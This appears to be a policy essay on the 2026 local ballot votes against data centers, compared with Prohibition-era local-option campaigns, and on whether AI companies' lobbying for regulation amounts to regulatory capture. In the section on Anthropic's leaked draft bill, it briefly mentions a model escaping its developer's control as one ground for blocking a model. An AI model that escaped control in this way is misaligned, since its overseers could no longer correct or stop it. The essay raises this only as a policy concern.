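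| Zoning rules for areas that had none | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Yes |
| Require a public vote on large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Yes |
| Require financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Yes |
| Approve a particular site or a developer's terms | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | No |
| Advisory questions | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio | Against data centers |
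| Stricter review of large industrial projects | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | No |

Only half of the 40 restrictive results created a ban or a moratorium, and nine had no legal force. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) therefore overstates the results in saying that voters everywhere but Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

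The bans also vary. Eight Ohio cities and villages prohibited data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of electricity, a limit well below the size of the disputed projects. Grove City's rule is closer to local option, since it lets residents vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville's rule covers one city-owned site, a former General Motors plant where a developer had proposed an $8 billion data center campus, according to Ballotpedia (2026).

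Opponents chose many of the places that voted. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and people are more likely to collect signatures where they expect to win. But the results do not seem to come only from unusually hostile towns. Mahoney reports that 77 percent of voters on these measures rejected data centers, and *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an NBC News exit poll in which 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new one in their community.

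### Piqua removes its commissioners

In Piqua, Ohio, a city of 20,000, Meta plans a $1 billion data center that could use up to 1,400 megawatts. Opponents started an online petition, *Save Piqua! Stop the data center* (2026), in March. They wrote that they were "not against progress" but would not give up their "water, tranquility, and financial stability" for it. Residents held protests outside the city's offices, and one citizens' group hired a lawyer and planned to sue, according to WHIO's *‘We’ve been ignored;’ Community gathers for another protest against data center plans* (2026).

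In November, voters in Piqua banned data centers and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor. News reports disagree about whether the ban covers every data center or only those above 25 megawatts, but Meta's planned data center would exceed that limit many times over. The city had already signed development and utility agreements with Meta, and AIStockWire's *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (2026) says it is unclear whether the ban applies to the project.

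The recall is the closest parallel in recent AI politics to the League's campaign against Governor Herrick, and in one way it's better evidence, because Republicans and Democrats can remove the same official in a recall without helping the other party. Herrick's opponents had to vote for a Democrat, and many opposed him for reasons unrelated to saloons. Piqua's voters may have been angry about both the data center and how the commissioners made the decision, but those complaints were at least closely connected.

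By December, residents of Union, Ohio, were collecting signatures to recall more than one city leader over a data center, according to WHIO's *Secretary of State responds to possible recall elections over Union data center* (2026).

### Harwood keeps its rules

In September 2025 the city council of Harwood, North Dakota, a city of fewer than a thousand people, rezoned 320 acres of farmland so that a Texas company, Applied Digital, could build a data center. Residents had learned of the project only weeks earlier. According to *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the mayor, Blake Hankey, had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company that July.

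Michael Swartz, a software developer worried about noise near an elementary school, helped form a group called Voices of Harwood. The group proposed amending the city's charter to require an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large industrial project. Voters rejected the proposal by 325 to 105.

The result was only partly a vote for data centers, though headlines described it that way. Greenwood (2026) explains in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the amendment would not have affected the existing project. It would also have covered other industries, and Hankey argued that a city of Harwood's size could not afford the reviews, an argument that even residents who disliked the data center could accept.

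The campaign may also have affected the result. The regional chamber of commerce and some residents paid for mailers against the amendment. Swartz complained that a rewritten ballot summary had made the proposal sound burdensome, and said he would probably have voted no if he had read only the summary (Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026)).

On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, also sided with a developer by letting the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center, according to Platt's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). Opponents had forced the vote by petition, but it concerned the financing, not whether the project could go ahead.

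In both Harwood and Clarksville, construction had begun before the vote. Residents were already living with a large building site that a restrictive vote would not have removed. By contrast, 82 percent of voters in Granville, Ohio, approved a ban although nobody had proposed a data center there. These cases are too few to prove a pattern, but opponents probably do better if they act before construction begins.

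### Governors and legislatures

Conserve Ohio, the main group behind the Ohio measures, first tried to ban data centers above 25 megawatts statewide. It needed about 413,000 valid signatures by July 1, 2026, and had collected 83,742 around the time it gave up on that year's ballot, according to Matter News' *Local Politics* (2026). Its volunteers then adapted the statewide text for individual towns, though the group still hopes to put its amendment on the 2027 ballot. Prohibitionists had also turned to local votes after their statewide campaigns of the 1880s.

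State legislators have introduced many moratorium bills but passed few. By May 2026, legislators in at least 11 states had introduced them, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026). New York passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centers. Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, and MultiState links her veto to growing interest in local ballot measures. Three of Maine's November measures were moratoriums, and the town of Hollis votes on another on December 8.

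The next governors may be more willing to sign. Maine's governor-elect, Hannah Pingree, and Georgia's, Keisha Lance Bottoms, have both called for a pause, as Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising a moratorium until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. About six weeks before the election, Abbott had ordered the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing data center permits.

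These candidates all won as Democrats in a very good year for Democrats, so data centers may not have decided any of their races. Ruddock herself cautions that a single issue rarely decides a statewide campaign. But a Republican governor of Texas apparently considered data centers enough of a political risk to act before voters did.

### Bills, water and noise

The complaints were mostly about how data centers affect their neighbors. *Voters across the country reject data centers*, by Whalen (2026), lists energy costs, pollution, water use, noise and the loss of farmland. In northern Florida, Jamil Davis of the group Black Voters Matter found that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers when he canvassed. An organizer in rural Ohio spoke of protecting the state's natural resources.

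Tax breaks also offended people. Texas exempts data centers from sales tax, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans saw the same officials closing their schools and "giving billions to data centers."

Almost none of this depends on what the computers are doing. A 25-megawatt limit applies equally to a building that trains the most capable AI model and one that stores family photographs. Someone worried about dangerous AI could vote for such a limit, but so could someone who uses a chatbot every day and doesn't want noise from a data center to keep them awake.

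In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, which is hard to reconcile with AI's low rank in Blue Rose Research's survey. But voters in the exit poll could presumably call several issues "major". The poll also combined AI with data centers, so it can't show how many voters were thinking about their electric bills and how many about AI itself.

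Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, called the votes an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". He may be right that people who organize against a data center will go on to question the technology. But they usually demand that the building go away, and many may stop campaigning when it does.

Voters in a local option election faced a harder choice than voters deciding on a data center, because closing a saloon took something away from its regular customers in the town. A town that refuses a data center keeps all its AI services, which come over the internet from elsewhere. This probably helps explain why data center opponents won 40 of 41 votes, while the League regularly lost even at its strongest. It also makes the results weak evidence that voters would accept a limit on AI that required them to give something up.

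### Volunteers with a shared text

Residents of Brown and Adams counties began the effort that grew into Conserve Ohio. The group had more than 1,000 volunteers collecting signatures and no paid collectors, according to The VW Independent. It helped ten cities and villages with charter amendments, and all ten passed. WYSO's *Two Urbana residents start petitions in response to data center dispute* (2026) reported that Nicole Nawman, who started the petition in Urbana, was also the group's lead organizer for her county.

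This resembles the League's combination of local supporters and a central office, although Conserve Ohio has no churches to supply regular donations. Its volunteers also needed few signatures. In Trenton, opponents collected 336 valid ones. The city council declined to put their ban on the ballot, but the Ohio Supreme Court ordered it to do so, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*.

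Reports of the campaigns mostly credit residents, environmental groups and community organizers. It is unclear whether AI safety groups gave money or advice. The two causes share allies, most visibly in Congress, where Senator Sanders sponsors both a national halt to new data centers and the ban on superintelligence. But safety groups would have little to add to an argument about noise, and some residents might trust a local campaign less if a national AI group paid for it.

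### Jobs and tax revenue

Developers reply that data centers bring construction work, permanent jobs, new infrastructure and property taxes. Nick Phillips of Applied Digital told Rogelberg that his company chose Harwood partly because it could have "a positive impact on the community", and that it held far more public meetings than the law required. After the elections, OpenAI and other companies began promising more benefits to towns that accept data centers.

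A small town can have good reason to take such an offer, because it collects the taxes while some of the costs, such as higher electricity prices, are spread across the region. People in the next town may therefore pay higher bills and get none of the revenue. The town's benefit also depends on what it gives up to attract the developer. Clarksville's agreements, for instance, replace ordinary taxes with negotiated payments.

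Lindsey Short of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association said Ohio should not "slam the door on major technology investment" but acknowledged that the public's frustration "does not come out of nowhere". Her position could be the basis for a compromise in which developers pay more of their own costs. Many residents would probably accept that, but it would do little for people who want to slow AI.

### Where the refused data centers go

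A local vote can stop a data center project. After voters in Oregon, Ohio, passed a ban, Vantage Data Centers announced that its plan there would not go forward as proposed. But each ban applies only within the city limits. AIStockWire notes that Trenton's ban does not cover an 18-building Amazon site just outside the city.

A dry town got rid of its own saloons even if residents could still order whiskey by rail. Similarly, a town that refuses a data center avoids the noise and keeps its farmland, wherever the developer builds instead. The benefit for electricity is smaller, because a data center in the next county may draw on the same grid. Moving the building does nothing to address the worry that AI systems will become dangerous.

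Local refusals could slow AI development only if developers ran short of other sites. The number of refusals matters less than the size of the projects refused. If each of the 17 bans passed in November had stopped a 250-megawatt data center, the size of one that Trenton's campaigners opposed, together they would have stopped 4,250 megawatts. That is less than the 6,400 megawatts planned at one Texas site, Nexus Hubbard, mostly for Anthropic.

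A few state governments could therefore limit data centers more than hundreds of towns could. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity. If those states blocked all of it and developers built two thirds of it elsewhere, the country would lose 15 percent of its planned capacity. The real loss would probably be smaller, because many restrictions would exempt sites already under construction or only make them more expensive.

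The effect of local refusals depends on how easily developers can find power elsewhere. Applied Digital chose Harwood partly for its access to energy, and the tracker Ohio Data Centers identifies the county around Columbus as a likely target largely because power is available there. If such places are scarce, refusals in a few of them could cause long delays. But developers can also supply their own power. Hilliard, a city near Columbus, is in court to stop Amazon and a utility from installing a very large set of fuel cells at an existing data center.

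Developers can also build abroad, and American users would hardly notice. A company that ran short of computing power might limit customers' use and keep training its best models, so a shortage would not necessarily slow the work that most worries safety campaigners. According to MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026), restrictions could substantially affect AI capacity. That seems plausible if Texas and several other large states act together, but the November votes alone don't seem enough.

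Uncertainty may deter some building before any state acts. Andrew Gula of Conserve Ohio told Matter News that once the group submits enough signatures for the 2027 ballot, every developer considering Ohio will have to allow for the chance that its project "will be illegal to build in a year". A developer that can choose between states might well start elsewhere.

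## AI companies that ask for rules, and the charge of regulatory capture

While towns were voting against data centers, several AI companies were asking Congress to regulate their industry. The League's history has no close parallel, because brewers and distillers never asked for Prohibition. But economists have long studied businesses that seek regulation and have reasons to distrust such requests.

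### Stigler and Yandle

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A business may want a subsidy, fixed prices or restrictions on a substitute, such as those dairy farmers wanted on margarine. It may also want the government to keep out new competitors, for example through licensing.

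Small groups have an advantage in getting such rules. Suppose a rule costs each of 130 million households $2 a year and divides the $260 million among four companies. Each company gains $65 million a year, enough to pay for many lobbyists, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon fighting over $2.

Stigler tested his theory on the truck weight limits that states set in the early 1930s. These limits tended to be lower where trucks competed more with railroads, and higher where many farmers owned trucks. He accepted that governments sometimes force rules on an unwilling industry, and gave heavy taxes on whiskey as an example.

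Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for federal regulators, added the moral campaigner in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists disapprove of drinking, so they support laws that close bars on Sundays. Bootleggers benefit from the same laws because their legal competitors have to close. A politician who votes for such a law can cite the Baptists' reasons and also please the bootleggers. The two groups don't have to meet or even like each other.

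Yandle's theory is most useful for explaining a law's details. Baptists may care only that the bars close, which leaves bootleggers free to lobby over hours and exemptions. A company can profit from a safety rule that the public needs, just as bootleggers can profit from closed bars even if the Baptists are right about drinking.

### What business donors wanted from Prohibition

John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, was a Baptist who did not drink. In a public letter in 1932, his son wrote that the family had given a total of $350,000 to all branches of the League from 1900 until the Eighteenth Amendment passed. That is roughly $18,000 a year, compared with the $1.4 million that the brewers' national association took in during 1914.

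S. S. Kresge, who owned a chain of cheap general stores, pledged $500,000 to the League in 1927. A retailer could hope that workers would spend in his stores what they had once spent in saloons. But the League had already won its amendment by then, so the pledge could only have helped defend it.

Employers wanted sober workers who turned up on Mondays. From 1911, states began passing workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for injuries no matter who was at fault, so accidents caused by drinking cost them more. The historian John Rumbarger argued in *Profits, Power, and Prohibition* (1989) that industrialists had driven the whole temperance movement for such reasons.

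Rumbarger's account is better at explaining why some rich men gave money than why the law passed. Every employer would gain from a sober workforce, including those who gave nothing, so each had a reason to let others pay. Employers could also ban drinking at work, as the railroads did, without amending the Constitution.

There is little sign that any of these donors shaped the law's text. The League and Representative Volstead's committee wrote most of it. The Volstead Act's full title includes ensuring an ample supply of alcohol for fuel and other uses, which counts against the popular story that Rockefeller wanted to eliminate alcohol as a competitor to gasoline.

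The businesses that profited most from Prohibition had not asked for it. Bootleggers owed their trade to it. California's grape growers had opposed it, but they enjoyed several years of high prices because the law let households make fruit juice, which many people allowed to ferment. A critic who alleges regulatory capture therefore has to show more than that a company gained from a law. It helps to know who proposed the clause that produced the gain.

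The younger Rockefeller had more influence on liquor law after he gave up on Prohibition. He publicly endorsed repeal in 1932 and paid for a study, *Toward Liquor Control* (1933), which recommended that states sell spirits themselves. Several states set up such systems.

### OpenAI asks for a license

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the license. OpenAI then had the best-known AI product in the world, and a license is the kind of barrier to entry that Stigler described. Altman did say the rules should not burden small companies.

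A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials for lighter rules. In 2022 the company had told them that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk" system, a label that would have brought heavy obligations under the European Union's planned AI law. A company can support licensing and still think that label is a mistake, but the public had heard only about the licensing.

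By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for the country's lead in AI. OpenAI had also asked the White House to relieve companies of state AI laws. Its position shifted again in 2026, when it backed mandatory audits in Illinois. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee that year.

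In a memo on November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI systems may become relative to people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the memo gives the government no role and includes no means of enforcement. Brockman is also one of the largest donors to Leading the Future.

### Anthropic's lobbying and gifts

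Anthropic has supported binding rules more consistently, and it has worked on their text. Dario Amodei described this work in a long post on December 7, 2026, which is covered in detail in a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). In 2024 he thought that California's SB 1047 would almost certainly be vetoed unless at least one large AI company supported it or was neutral. He sketched several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, wrote much of the company's letter proposing amendments and called the governor.

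In that letter, Anthropic asked legislators to drop a planned state agency and to limit enforcement before harm occurred. The legislators accepted several of the changes, and Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

Anthropic endorsed the next bill, SB 53, in September 2025. The law cost Anthropic little because the company already published the kind of safety framework it requires. Less careful competitors would have to spend more to comply. Amodei says the company later pushed for stronger bills than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and he believes it played a key part in the Illinois law.

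Anthropic also paid for advocacy. In February 2026 it announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action (Anthropic, 2026), and in July it gave another $20 million (Anthropic, 2026). Both gifts are solely for public education and policy work, not for elections.

The nonprofit had raised $80 million by the end of June, before the second gift, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic had therefore given no more than 40 percent of the total by late July. Brad Carson, who leads the group, told CNBC that employees of OpenAI and Google had also given.

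Although Anthropic's $40 million can't be used to influence elections, it can make it easier for Public First Action to spend other donors' money on them. A nonprofit of this type may not make elections its primary activity. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, people usually take this to mean that elections must account for less than half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections and stay under that limit. Without Anthropic's money, it would first have to find other money for education.

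Anthropic denied in February that the policies it was funding were for its own benefit. It said they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. That is a fair description of the disclosure rules, but in both announcements Anthropic also called for tighter controls on chip exports. In July it also called for action against distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on another model's answers. Both measures would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and both can also be defended on national security grounds, so they fit Yandle's pattern better than the disclosure rules do.

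### The draft that leaked

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). In July the company said governments should ultimately be able to slow or block the deployment of dangerous models. On October 16 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and many of its usual allies thought it would do nearly the opposite.

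Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It also had to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

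Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would have had to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking it. The draft would also have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

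Outside evaluators could have certified themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July, would instead have the government license the evaluators.

Parts of the draft were stricter than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security and on AI systems that carry out AI research. Anthropic also had a reason to want a judge involved, since it was, by Hashim's account, the target of a "capricious" executive branch. A company that fears political punishment may want court review even if it sincerely favors strong rules. That fear would not explain why evaluators needed no license.

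Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft bill put the company's published ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what it wanted. He admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people assume anyone who circulates a bill is asking for what is in it, so Anthropic seemed willing to accept those terms.

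Amodei took responsibility for the mistakes in December but said he had never read the draft, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said congressional offices had requested the text and his team had gone beyond what he intended. That may well be true, but a congressional aide with little time could have copied the draft into a real bill whether or not he had read it.

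### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a much stronger law. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants companies to slow down. His outline has five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models and could block a release or a training run.
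- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to develop the next one.
- An agency would hold back models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards.

Parekh reports that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states could exceed in most areas, and that he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Both positions are hard to reconcile with the October draft's treatment of state laws. The criticism may have changed his mind, or the draft may never have reflected his views.

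Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of the waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposes for everyone. The difference is consistent with his argument that companies cannot slow down much unless their competitors do too. It is also consistent with self-interest, because a compulsory wait could preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead. The effect on competition would depend on whether companies with weaker models also had to wait.

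David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his reasoning: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb." He thought the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If audits, reports and extra staff cost $5 million a year, that is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 1 percent for one that takes in $500 million. A startup that takes in $5 million could not pay, because the cost would equal its entire revenue.

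Exempting smaller companies answers most of this objection. The three state laws apply their full duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the startup would be exempt. The cost would be hardest on a company that had just passed that threshold. Amodei's outline is about frontier models, so a law based on it would presumably not cover a bank that adapts a small model for its own use.

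But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Whatever either side's motives, exempting these models protects small businesses but leaves a possible danger unregulated. Regulating them would strengthen Sacks's case.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks would rather rely on product liability, meaning lawsuits over harm that a product has caused. Amodei wants to keep liability as well. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without anyone having to write technical standards, but it works poorly for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company could pay.

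The political scientist Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that government should regulate it. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's influence over the rules because Anthropic is winning the race those rules would slow down. He would object even if all of Amodei's proposals were sensible.

### Five tests for a bill

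A reader can check a bill for regulatory capture without knowing anyone's motives. The table applies five tests to California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

| Test | SB 53, California | FRONTIER Act, federal |
|---|---|---|
| Who is exempt? | Developers with revenue below $500 million, from most duties | Developers below revenue and spending thresholds |
| Do costs rise faster for small firms? | Only just above the threshold, and costs are low | Only just above the threshold, but annual audits make costs higher |
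| Who writes the standards? | Each company writes its own framework | Companies write frameworks under federal rules, and officials license assessors for the largest |
| Does it remove state rules or liability? | It stops cities and counties from regulating frontier models | It overrides new state duties in three areas, with no expiry date |
| Do rivals and independent critics support it? | Anthropic, labor and safety groups did, and technology trade groups opposed it | Public Knowledge prefers it to the earlier draft, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants changes |

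SB 53 does not look like an attempt to keep out competitors. Legislators raised the revenue threshold, which exempted more small firms, and the industry's own trade associations fought the bill. Its weakness is that companies set their own standards. Any regulatory capture in California took the form of a weaker law, through the 13 concessions that legislators made to the bill's opponents.

The FRONTIER Act gives officials more power, which makes it harder for a company to set its own test but also makes those officials worth lobbying. A large developer could press for licensing rules that suit its own methods, or hire the people who wrote them. Because the bill has no expiry date, states could not step in if that happened.

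Anthropic's October draft does worse on the last three tests because it did not require evaluators to be licensed, it removed state powers, and independent critics who usually agree with the company opposed it.

The most informative test is probably whether critics support a bill, because specialists may notice a clause that an ordinary reader would miss. It still matters who pays those critics. Praise from Public First Action for a bill that Anthropic wanted would be weak evidence, since Anthropic is one of the group's largest donors.

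### Why a company might prefer to lobby quietly

The League needed crowds and letters because votes were its main asset. An AI company has few votes to offer, but it knows a great deal about its own models, and legislators need that knowledge when they write definitions. Public pressure could also work against the company. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that people in Congress and the White House regarded AI leaders as a serious political liability.

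A small change in wording can help a company more than a public victory. If a rule requires audits only for models "released to the public", a developer can use a more capable model internally for a year without an audit. Few voters would notice the phrase, and no scorecard would record who suggested it.

In 2006, the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff described lobbying as a "legislative subsidy". In their theory, lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, drafts and labor that a small office lacks. The congressional offices that asked Anthropic for bill text fit this description. The legislator gets a bill sooner, and the company writes the first version, which everyone else must then argue about.

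For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how AI companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers treat as the problem. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine mentioned its control of information. The experts worried mainly that the industry would obtain weak rules, no rules or rules focused on the wrong goals. Sacks's worry, that big companies will get rules strict enough to hurt small ones, was less prominent.

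The interviews record what experts believed and don't measure how much any method changed a law. Some experts may have been more likely to notice methods they already disapproved of. But the California concessions and the October draft both fit their main concern.

Quiet lobbying becomes a liability when the public learns of it. Amodei's December post drew nearly 1.9 million views and angry questions about why a company's chief executive was designing American law. Exposure hurt the brewers more in 1915 and 1916, but they had broken election laws and hidden behind front groups, whereas drafting a bill for a congressional office is legal and common.

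Publication also improved the result. Within four days of the leak, after specialists had read the clauses on courts, evaluators and state laws, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its draft. A legislature could get the same benefit without a leak by requiring companies to publish any bill text they give to its members.
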